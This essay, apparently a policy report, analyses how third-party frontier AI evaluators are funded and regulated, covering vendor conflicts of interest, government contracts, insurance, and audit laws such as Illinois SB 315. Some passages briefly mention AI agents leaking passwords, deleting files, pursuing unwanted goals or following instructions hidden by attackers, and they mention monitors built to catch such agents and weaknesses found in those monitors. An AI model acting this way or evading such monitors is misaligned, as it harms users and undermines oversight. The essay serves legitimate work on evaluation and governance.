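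A vendor that sells both tests and fixes gains by making a problem look serious before it sells the fix, and by making it look solved afterwards. A developer that buys both from the same vendor could therefore overpay for the fix and then trust it too much.

Combining the jobs also has advantages. Someone who has watched a model's training may know where to look for trouble and can suggest a fix while it is still easy to make. In DeAngelo's terms, Goodfire could be more likely than an outsider to discover a problem but less likely to report it publicly. The model would still be safer if OpenAI acted on what Goodfire found. But Goodfire's work is not an independent opinion on the result, even though OpenAI announced it alongside the assessments by Apollo, METR and Transluce.

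Instead of banning vendors from selling both services to the same developer, a rule could bar them only from doing both on the same model. Even that rule could be hard to follow in a field with only two or three specialists.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, has also invested in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes the company as "Anthropic-backed". IT之家's Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, puts the investment at $1 million in 2025, which is tiny for a company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. According to the summary, Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run than OpenAI's offer. That plan probably affects Goodfire's research more than Anthropic's stake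 does, because it gives the company a reason to work on problems that developers will pay to solve.

### Other reasons to study the same risks

Evaluators might concentrate on hacking, biological weapons and scheming even if developers paid them nothing, because major donors want this work too. Open Philanthropy, an early funder of evaluators, has called for more demanding tests of abilities "relevant to catastrophic risks". Leicht argues that donors who care about AI safety kept evaluators going in the early years and let them study long-term risks that ordinary customers wouldn't pay them to examine.

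He also blames public attention. A frightening result about what a model can do gets headlines, and the headline is almost as striking if the model does it 1% of the time as if it does it 50% of the time. Evaluators therefore have little reason to do the slower work of measuring how often a model misbehaves. Dave and colleagues list media sentiment and past incidents among the things funders consider, so publicity can also influence the next round of research.

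Many researchers also chose this work because they fear a catastrophe. METR, which takes no fees, is trying to influence what developers want evaluated. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to assess whether models pursue unwanted goals, whether a developer's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR has partly succeeded, since OpenAI agreed to an assessment of misbehaviour but limited it to one training run. Thezvi reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

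Developers' safety policies could also explain the pattern, since a developer that has promised to check for biological risks will naturally order tests for them. The Frontier Model Forum presents outside assessments as support for these policies, both for testing what a model can do and for testing the developer's safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contrasts policies that focus solely on catastrophic risk with those of NVIDIA and Cohere, which emphasise risks in particular fields.

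But developers write these policies themselves, so this explanation partly overlaps with buying power. A policy may just be how a developer's preferences reach its vendors. It may also reflect years of argument from researchers and governments, in which case developers are paying for work that evaluators persuaded them to want.

### When an order improves the research

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they can act on what evaluators find. For example, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, could become if criminals trained it further. Few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to repeat OpenAI's experiments, so the company asked outside assessors to review its methods instead.

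Over several weeks, OpenAI shared its test results and training details, and the assessors recommended changes. OpenAI says that it changed its experiments in response, published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Researchers working on their own initiative would have had neither the details nor much chance of changing the experiments. OpenAI is describing its own success, but readers can judge some of its decisions from the public list of rejected advice.

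A developer's order can also stop researchers from spending a year on a question whose answer nobody will use. But developers pay for answers that are useful to them. A developer has little reason to buy a careful study of its electricity use if the main readers would be regulators and critics.

Esposito and Zhang therefore argue that governments should fund tests of frontier models as a public good, as they fund other scientific measurement, and should legally protect that work from the companies being evaluated. They also want public institutes to recruit and pay top experts in many fields. Their argument is strongest for subjects that developers would rather avoid and weaker for a problem like the one with gpt-oss, where the developer urgently needed an answer and had most of the relevant information.

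### How to separate the causes

A change in OpenAI's safety policy offers one way to test whether developers' purchases steer evaluators. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had already reached its "medium" risk level. If purchases steer vendors, OpenAI's vendors should have done less work on persuasion after that date than on subjects that stayed in the policy, while academics continued much as before. If the vendors' own beliefs matter more, they should have kept studying persuasion with other funding.

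It seems that an evaluator's research can follow the needs of the people who will use the results, even when someone else pays. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes grants to two research groups, FAR.AI and Apart Research, for work on manipulation tests that the EU AI Office needed to enforce the AI Act. Apart's $200,000 grant pays for a six-month task force. Both groups may already have been interested in manipulation, so this is only weak evidence.

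Researchers could also sort the 519 evaluations in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* by risk as well as funder. If paid and unpaid evaluators with similar skills study the same risks, fees probably aren't the main reason they chose those risks. Researchers could then compare hiring dates with contract dates. A vendor that hired its first biologists a year before its first biology contract was probably following its own judgement or a donor's, although it may have been guessing what developers would buy next.

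The cleanest test of whether developers' purchases steer vendors' research would be for a donor to give randomly chosen vendors unconditional grants, each large enough to replace a developer's contract. If these vendors kept studying hacking and scheming, their own interests would look like the better explanation for that focus. If they moved to other risks more often than the vendors not chosen, developers' orders had probably been holding them back. The donor would need to wait several years for results, because a vendor that employs twenty hackers can't quickly become good at studying manipulation.

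## Whether governments, businesses and insurers can replace developers' money

An evaluator could depend less on developers by selling to governments, businesses or insurers, or by raising donations. How much this helps depends on what the new customers buy. If they pay for different work by different staff, the evaluator can gain many clients and still be unable to afford to lose one developer.

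Suppose a vendor earns $10 million a year, including $2 million from each of four developers. Its frontier testers cost $7 million a year, and its other work breaks even. The vendor then finds new customers who pay $6 million a year. The largest developer's share of revenue falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the four developers' combined share falls from 80% to 50%.

If one developer leaves, though, the other three pay $6 million for a team that costs $7 million. The table shows whether the new work could cover the remaining $1 million.

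| New work worth $6 million | Cost of the new work | What it frees for the frontier team | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing | $1 million |
| Monitoring software, low profit | $5.8 million | $0.2 million of profit | $0.8 million |
| Monitoring software, high profit | $4.5 million | $1.5 million of profit | None |
| Government hacking tests, low profit | $5.8 million, including $1 million for freelance testers | $0.2 million of profit, plus $1 million if the team replaces the freelancers | None |

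The low-profit software reduces the largest client's share as much as the hacking tests do, but leaves the vendor almost as exposed as before. High-profit software protects the team, as long as the owners are willing to spend the profit on testers who have no client. That profit wouldn't be enough if two developers left, because the gap would then be $3 million.

Government contracts for similar tests give a vendor's testers better alternatives to working for developers, so these contracts should raise the price that developers have to pay. Software sales don't improve those alternatives, although the cash may help the vendor hold out for longer in negotiations.

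A vendor with profitable software could also respond to a bad offer by closing its frontier team. It would then be independent of developers but would no longer test their models.

### Government contracts

Governments buy the work that most resembles what developers buy. The UK's AI Security Institute has hired several of the developers' vendors. Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, lists an award to Irregular under its old name, Pattern Labs, and the register also lists later awards to Irregular, Gray Swan and Faculty. The institute's largest known contract for frontier testing is in Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

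In the US, the buyer is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced agreements with five contractors. HigherGov (2025), which tracks federal contracts, describes an order for hacking tests.

| Contractor | Period | Work | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
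| Irregular | February to April 2024 | Hacking tests, analysis of safeguards, advice | £293,151 | Contracts Finder |
| Irregular | September 2024 to June 2025 | Designing evaluations of frontier models | £459,000 | Contracts Finder |
| Irregular | September 2024 to June 2025 | New attacks on models and defences against them | £459,875 | Contracts Finder |
| Gray Swan | January to March 2024 | Safeguards and measurement of hacking ability | £128,770 | Contracts Finder |
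| Gray Swan | June to October 2024 | Private hacking challenges, tests of agents' safeguards | £440,000 | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | November 2024 to March 2025 | Mapping ways to attack closed models | £298,630 | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities UK | From July 2025 | Research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy | £2.5 million at first, up to £5 million | Find a Tender |
| SecureBio and four others | From August 2025 | Chemical and biological tests | Up to $3 million in total | NIST |
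| Analygence | September 2025 to August 2026 | Hacking tasks for frontier models | $813,700 committed, up to $2.1 million | HigherGov |

Irregular's three UK government contracts total about £1.2 million over 16 months, or roughly $1.1 million a year. On the cost assumptions used earlier, that would cover between an eighth and a quarter of the annual costs of a 25-person company. Irregular was probably smaller than that in 2024, so the government may have been one of its most important clients. A vendor in that position relies less on developers, but some of that reliance has shifted to a ministry.

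The contracts are also short. Gray Swan's second one lasted four months and Faculty's less than five, and such short terms make it risky to hire permanent staff for the work. Some of the contract values may also be maximums. One of Irregular's contracts, for example, was for six months, with an optional three more.

The institute has spent larger sums on intermediaries. It paid the consultancy Capgemini £1.875 million to help it contract with organisations that develop evaluations (Contracts Finder, 2025). Another £2.3 million went to Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations (Contracts Finder, 2025). Some of this money presumably reached evaluators, but the award notices don't show how much. A big testing budget can also go to people whose skills differ from those of evaluators. Prolific, which recruits people to take part in studies, received a £5 million award (Find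 Tender, *AI Security Institute*).

The institute seems to have had few suppliers to choose from at first. It gave Irregular its first contract without a competition, on the grounds that nobody else could do the work (Find a Tender). It gave the same reason for hiring Gryphon Scientific for £267,618 (Find a Tender, *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes*, 2024) and Turing Innovations for £160,750 (Find a Tender, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*).

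By July 2025, 18 organisations were bidding for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The institute gave quality a weight of 70% and price only 20%, but with 18 bidders it could replace a difficult supplier much more easily than before. The comparison may exaggerate the change, since the contracts were for different work and a buyer can legally skip a competition when there is only one possible supplier.

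The American contracts offer less than their headline values suggest. NIST's $3 million ceiling covers one year and four possible one-year extensions. If the five contractors split the full amount equally over five years, each would get $120,000 a year, which might not pay for one specialist. This kind of agreement also sets the terms for future orders but does not guarantee any.

The work is close to frontier testing. Signature Science, one of the five contractors, describes experts posing as malicious users to see whether a model will help them cause harm. But Deloitte and Battelle are among the others, so SecureBio has to compete with much larger organisations for each order. Skilled evaluators can also be ineligible. NIST restricted the Analygence order to small businesses already on one of its cybersecurity contracts, and only two bid.

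The EU's AI Office offers longer contracts. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* describes six lots, five on different risks and one on software for testing AI agents. The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The work will last three years and include red-teaming and assessments of frontier models. The other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, and three more organisations are subcontractors.

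The lots may differ in size, but an equal split would give this one €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year shared among six organisations. SecureBio (2026) nevertheless described this lot as its second major government contract for biological tests, after the one from CAISI. Some of the EU's money goes to organisations that don't specialise in testing frontier models, such as the consultancy Technopolis, which is working on the lot about risks to society (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work*, 2026).

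The terms of the tender could create a new form of hold-up. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* asks contractors to develop evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission. An evaluator couldn't sell those tools to a developer or another government, so they would be nearly worthless if it lost the Commission as a client. SecureBio is partly protected because it will also supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, that it can use elsewhere.

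Governments can test models themselves, just as developers can. The UK institute's technical staff could do some of the work the institute buys, and NIST describes its own staff red-teaming AI agents. An in-house team strengthens a government's position in negotiations with vendors, but also means that an independent organisation is still testing models if a vendor closes.

### Products for businesses

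Apollo Research's Watcher blocks dangerous actions by AI coding agents, such as leaking a password or deleting a company's files. Apollo launched it with the networking company Tailscale in February 2026. Apollo's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) presents Watcher as a product for organisations that are moving from one experimental agent to hundreds and can't review everything the agents do.

Watcher's customers could eventually become an important source of income, but Apollo Research has since made a version free, as it announced in *Watcher is now self-serve*. Businesses can ask for an enterprise version. Apollo has published no revenue figure for Watcher, so the free version's users don't show that the product can pay for frontier testing.

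Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* estimates that the standard version of Watcher adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running an agent. If Apollo charged that amount, its customers would together have to spend $120 million to $200 million a year on agents for it to earn the $6 million in the earlier example, and Apollo would still have to pay for Watcher's computing power. Apollo could charge more, but Bratton's *‘Guardian’ Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that large companies such as ServiceNow are developing similar products.

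The product does use some of Apollo's research. Apollo tuned it using tens of thousands of records of real coding agents, and people who understand how agents misbehave can work on both the product and evaluations. Software engineers and salespeople are harder to move between the two. When Apollo raised its first investment round, it said the money was for building out the product, so investors may not want it spent on testers who have lost a client.

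Watcher also depends on the developers in a new way. It connects to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both companies have their own systems for deciding whether an agent may take its next action. A developer could include a good enough monitor with its agent at no extra charge, leaving Apollo with little to sell. It could also change the agent in ways that stop Watcher from working properly until Apollo adapts it.

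Apollo has tested both of these competing systems. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* describes pilots with Anthropic and then, in September 2026, with OpenAI. Apollo found weaknesses and is helping OpenAI fix them. Publicising those weaknesses could win customers for Watcher, but it could also annoy the two companies whose products Watcher needs. Apollo would have neither incentive if it sold only evaluations.

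Gray Swan sells a similar product but has published only its growth rate, so neither company has shown that business customers can support a frontier-testing team. Business customers may also share a developer's interests. A company that sells software built on Claude, for instance, would have little reason to welcome a damaging report about the model.

### Insurance

An insurer has to estimate how often a customer will make a claim and how much each claim will cost. It charges enough to cover the expected losses, its own costs and a profit. An assessment can help the insurer estimate how often claims will occur by showing how easily an AI system fails.

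Suppose an insurer covers AI systems against a $10 million loss. Half of its applicants have a 2% chance of such a loss each year and half have a 10% chance. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it has to charge each at least $600,000. If a reliable test identified the safer companies, the insurer could charge them as little as $200,000, so a safer company would be willing to pay up to $400,000 for the test.

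The riskier companies would rather not take the test, since it would raise their minimum premium to $1 million, but the insurer could charge the same minimum to any company that refused. An insurer that pays the claims loses money if a test is too lenient, so it has a reason to choose a strict evaluator. This arrangement would improve on issuer-pays as long as the insurer, not the company being tested, chose the evaluator.

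The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines insurance with audits and certification, has probably gone furthest with this idea. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million. One of the investors was Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, so this alternative also has a personal link to a developer.

AIUC's certificate helped ElevenLabs get insurance for its AI voice agents, which businesses use for customer support and sales. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitate real failures, such as an agent making things up or following instructions an attacker has hidden in its input. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than three million agents on the company's platform.

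That is about 417 tests per category. If the tests were independent and none found a failure, they would rule out failure rates above roughly 0.7% in the situations tested. An insurer would also need to know how often those situations arise with real customers and what a failure would cost. Those figures have to come from claims or other records of past losses, which are scarce for new AI products.

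Red-teamers could do some of this work, and they wouldn't need access to an unreleased model. But an insurer writing a policy for voice agents has no reason to hire someone who can tell whether a model could help build a biological weapon. AIUC also organises its own certification and has to cover its costs from its $15 million, so it isn't yet an obvious customer for Irregular or Apollo.

Catastrophic risks are much harder to insure. If thousands of insured businesses use the same model, one flaw could lead all of them to claim at once. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that discounts for assessed companies will be difficult to introduce because AI's risks are systemic and global, and that strong liability laws are also necessary. A developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance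 against it.

Insurers and evaluators may also be waiting for each other. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. Evaluators could provide one, but someone would have to pay for it before insurers collected any premiums to cover the cost. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill that would create demand by law.

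Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers now exclude AI risks from their policies because of AI-related losses, which leaves a gap for specialists and start-ups. Trout now works at AIUC but finished the research before joining.

### Donations

So far, donations are the only alternative to developers' money that has clearly been large enough to support a private frontier-testing team. METR, which costs an estimated $4 million to $19 million a year, has run mainly on donations, and Transluce also relies on them. Taxpayers fund a larger team at the UK's AI Security Institute, but the awards in the table to Irregular, Gray Swan and Faculty total only about £2.1 million over 16 months.

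Despite METR's success, donors may not be able to support every evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" for a larger system. They propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a shared fund. They estimated that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. The money would still come from developers, but the fund would choose and pay the evaluators.

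### Money without access

Evaluators funded by governments, businesses or insurers would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Even CAISI works with AI companies on a voluntary basis, according to ExecutiveGov.

Access may become more important as evaluators attempt more ambitious work. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access employees have, because tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The following month, it said it would focus mainly on embedded evaluations instead of red-teaming developers' monitoring systems from outside. Even if Watcher makes Apollo less dependent on developers' fees, its evaluation work could come to depend more on their permission.

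## What legal requirements for outside assessment do to the evaluator's position

A law can force a developer to let an outside assessor in, which money from governments, businesses or insurers can't do. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California passed two laws about who may do this kind of work.

Laws on outside assessment can require an assessment, restrict who may carry it out, decide who chooses and pays the assessor, or protect what the assessor reports. So far, lawmakers have mostly required assessments and set qualifications for assessors. They have left developers to choose and pay their assessors, so a developer that dislikes one audit can hire someone else for the next.

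### How each kind of rule changes the bargaining

In the bargaining model used earlier, the price of a test depends partly on the developer's best alternative to hiring the evaluator, *d_b*. Without a legal requirement, the developer can rely on in-house testing. With one, it can break the law or hire another qualified assessor, whichever leaves it better off:

d_b = max(h − F, r)

Here *h* is the value of in-house testing alone, *F* is the developer's expected loss from fines and bad publicity if it breaks the law, and *r* is the value it would get from the next-best qualified assessor, minus the fee.

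A legal requirement for outside assessment raises *F* above zero. Rules on who qualifies as an assessor lower *r* by leaving the developer fewer firms to choose from, though they can also raise the evaluator's cost, *c*. If a public body assigned the assessor, the developer couldn't use *r* as a threat, because it would have no right to hire the rival.

Rules that protect reporting have little direct effect on the price of an evaluation. They weaken an evaluator's incentive to hide problems, either by reducing what it loses by reporting them or by increasing what it loses by hiding them.

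The table uses the earlier example, in which a test is worth 10 to the developer and costs the evaluator 2, in-house testing is worth 6, and the two sides split the gain equally. It assumes that a rival evaluator also has costs of 2 and would work for as little as that.

| Situation | Developer's best alternative | Price | Evaluator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement, no rival | 6 | 3 | 1 |
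| Requirement with a penalty of 6, no rival | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Requirement with a penalty of 1, no rival | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Requirement with a penalty of 6, rival's test worth 7 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Requirement with a penalty of 6, rival's test worth 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The requirement doubles the price of an evaluator that nobody can replace, but an evaluator with an equally good rival gains nothing, because the developer could already have used that rival to push the price down to 2. A small penalty for noncompliance limits the gain as much as a mediocre rival does.

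### The rules compared

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The table compares the Illinois law with California's two new laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The texts of the state laws are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

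| Rule | Who chooses and pays | What independence means | What the public sees | Must a developer explain a dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay can't depend on results | A summary and a redacted copy of the report | No |
| California SB 813, voluntary | The company, if it wants an assessment | No operational or management dependence; pay can't depend on results | The state's criteria for verifiers, but no findings | No |
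| California AB 1405, registration from 2029 | Normally the audited company | No relationship likely to impair judgement; no auditing of one's own work | The auditor's registration details, but no findings | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer chooses; the code doesn't settle who pays | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | No separate public report required | No |

### What Illinois requires

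SB 315 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. It doesn't have to test whether a model can hack or deceive. The plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks, but the act sets no minimum for how much it must use them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's existing policies as providing for outside evaluations "as appropriate". An auditor would struggle to show that a developer had broken a promise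 that vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own plan, which gives it a reason to avoid more specific promises.

Irregular and Apollo therefore gain little directly, because a developer can legally skip their model tests. They might gain indirectly, because the act requires the auditor to have experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could win the audit and hire a specialist to help, which would give the specialist a customer other than a developer. But the accounting firm would still want the developer's business next year, and it might pass that pressure on to the specialist.

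A developer that doesn't have an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. If an audit cost $2 million, skipping it once could be cheaper than buying it. A developer would probably still comply, because the state's attorney general would have to sue it in public, and customers would notice. But the act provides only for fines and doesn't let the state stop a developer from releasing an unaudited model.

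The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, so Anthropic, which reportedly has a small stake in Goodfire, apparently couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor. Accenture is a harder case because it has a large consulting business built on Anthropic's models. A broad reading of the term would rule Accenture out, while a narrow one would let it audit a company whose success it depends on. The act also doesn't limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one developer, whereas financial auditing has 15% thresholds. The act allows auditors to be paid but doesn't require it, so METR could do an audit with donors' money.

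Auditors get a legal right to see all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, which should make them less dependent on a developer's goodwill. But the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and it doesn't give auditors a right to sue, so an auditor refused a document would have to persuade the attorney general to act. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends giving these disputes to a neutral arbitrator whose decision would bind both sides.

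The reporting rules are stronger than those in many current contracts. The auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. It must also disclose any conflicts of interest, which few evaluation reports have done. The developer can redact the report for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but not to avoid embarrassment, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

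A developer could get around these rules by dismissing an auditor early. Its duty to publish begins when it receives the audit report, so it could read a critical draft, end the contract and hire someone else. The developer would still need a completed audit from the replacement, and outsiders could notice the change by comparing the auditors named in each year's report. But unlike a listed US company that changes its financial auditor, the developer wouldn't have to disclose any disagreement that led to the change.

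Only developers can be fined under the act, so an auditor that is too lenient with a developer faces little risk from it. The lead auditor must sign the report, which at least puts their own reputation at stake.

Developers can also influence what auditors look for while lawmakers are still writing the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments to the auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic, Republican senators and the state's emergency management agency. It isn't clear how much Anthropic influenced the changes.

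### California's rules for assessors

SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one. But if somebody sues a company over harm from its AI system, the court can consider that the company had an audit meeting a standard identified under the law. The audit wouldn't settle the case, but its possible use in court could make an assessment more valuable to a developer, which would raise *v* in the bargaining model.

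The law lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess at "reasonable market rates". This doesn't protect verifiers from low prices, because the few buyers in a small market may already have pushed the market rate down. Verifiers must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. The agency could interpret this phrase to include needing a developer's free computing power, or to cover only closer ties, such as shared staff.

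Verifiers will have to report to the state each year any changes in funding that could affect their independence. These reports could make it easier to measure how much verifiers depend on developers, especially if the agency asks what share of revenue comes from each large client.

AB 1405 is compulsory, but it applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit must register with the state. Ordinary red-teaming and tests of what a model can do probably fall outside the law.

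Registered auditors may not audit anything they materially helped to design, develop or operate. If Irregular had helped to build a developer's safeguards, it couldn't audit them for compliance. An auditor also can't assign people to audit work they were materially responsible for as the company's employees in the previous 12 months. Both rules make sense, but they exclude some of the people who know the systems best.

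The audited company receives the findings and doesn't have to publish them, but the report must state any important gaps in the auditor's access. Under AB 1405, auditors also may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the state or punish those who do, so an employee told to soften a report in breach of the law could report that instruction to the state.

*Key Institutional Considerations* describes a different approach in Connecticut, where a pilot programme will approve at most five verifiers. The programme is voluntary, so companies can choose not to use any of them. The limit would give approved verifiers more bargaining power if companies had to use one.

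### The EU code and its exceptions

The EU code covers tests of the model itself. Developers that sign it commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

The code exempts developers from using outside evaluators in two main cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as another model that the developer can properly compare it with. The second is when the developer searched early but couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

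The exception for failed searches weakens evaluators when they are scarce, which is when they would otherwise have the most bargaining power. An evaluator that nobody could replace might refuse to work without two extra weeks of testing. But if the developer could show that it had searched properly and found nobody else, it might be able to proceed without an outside evaluator. In the model, *F* would fall to zero when *r* was low, and the developer could rely on in-house testing again.

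The code also bars developers from retaliating against outside evaluators for publishing findings from tests done after a model's release. This protection is useful, but an evaluator would find it hard to prove that a developer chose another firm for its next model because of a bad report.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would require an annual independent audit of each large developer. The biggest, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the verifier would judge whether a developer's safety plan was good enough, while the auditor would check whether the developer followed it.

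Judging the plan is closer to what specialist evaluators do, so they could gain more from this bill than from the Illinois law. Developers could still choose among verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce. Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that helped develop the idea of independent verifiers, praises the bill for creating a competitive market. Competition might improve the verifiers' methods, but it would also make a developer's threat to switch more believable.

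The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable, which would give verifiers a stronger reason to be honest. In the earlier example of an auditor with four equal clients and no liability, exposure cost the auditor half of its other business, and the chance of exposure had to reach two thirds before honesty was more profitable. If exposure cost the auditor all of its other business, that threshold would fall to one third.

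The discussion draft that preceded the bill would have weakened another reason for verifiers to be honest, the risk of being sued. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, it gave them immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would have protected honest verifiers from lawsuits by angry developers, but it would also have prevented people harmed by a verifier's careless mistakes from suing it.

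OpenAI supports mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI already uses outside evaluators and a law would make its competitors bear similar costs.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a floor vote on a combined package was possible in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would replace the frontier safety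 laws of Illinois, California and New York with federal rules, so Illinois's audit requirement might never take effect.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, puts less pressure on developers than any of these laws would. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment but no fine.

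Developers would keep at least some choice over their assessors under all the laws and the EU code. Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund would remove that choice by selecting and paying evaluators itself. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests a smaller change for disputed findings. A fund administrator would pick other verifiers to review them, and any unresolved dispute would stay on the record. A developer would then gain less by replacing an assessor that had criticised it.

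### Few buyers, more sellers

These laws create more work for assessors without adding many buyers. If five developers each spent $2 million a year on a required audit, the whole market would be worth $10 million a year, about the lowest estimate given earlier for the annual costs of a 50-person vendor. An auditor that won one of the five contracts would have 20% of the market, and losing that contract could hurt it as much as losing a big client would hurt Irregular now.

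More laws wouldn't necessarily create much more work for evaluators. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law that has equivalent requirements, including independent audits. SB 813 requires the state agency to reuse similar assessments where practical. This saves developers money, but one assessor's judgement could then satisfy several governments.

At first, the shortage of qualified people could help evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that the pool of such people overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators they already hire. But Illinois set its audit requirement to start almost 18 months after its law was signed, which gives large consultancies time to prepare. Accenture already owns Faculty, and Deloitte has an agreement to test models for the US government.

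Accounting firms could move into compliance audits quickly, because checking whether a company followed its own procedures is close to what they do now. AB 1405 makes this easier because it lets licensed accounting firms meet most of its independence rules by following their own profession's standards. They would need longer to learn to test whether a model can build a weapon or hide its intentions, but Illinois doesn't require those tests. The audit requirement may therefore strengthen specialist evaluators' position only briefly.

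How long that period lasts will depend partly on how strictly regulators treat conflicts of interest. Large consultancies often sell services built on developers' models. If regulators disqualified them from auditing for this reason, developers would have fewer auditors to choose from and the specialists would have more bargaining power. Otherwise, developers could choose among several large firms, many of which would also want to keep the developers as business partners.
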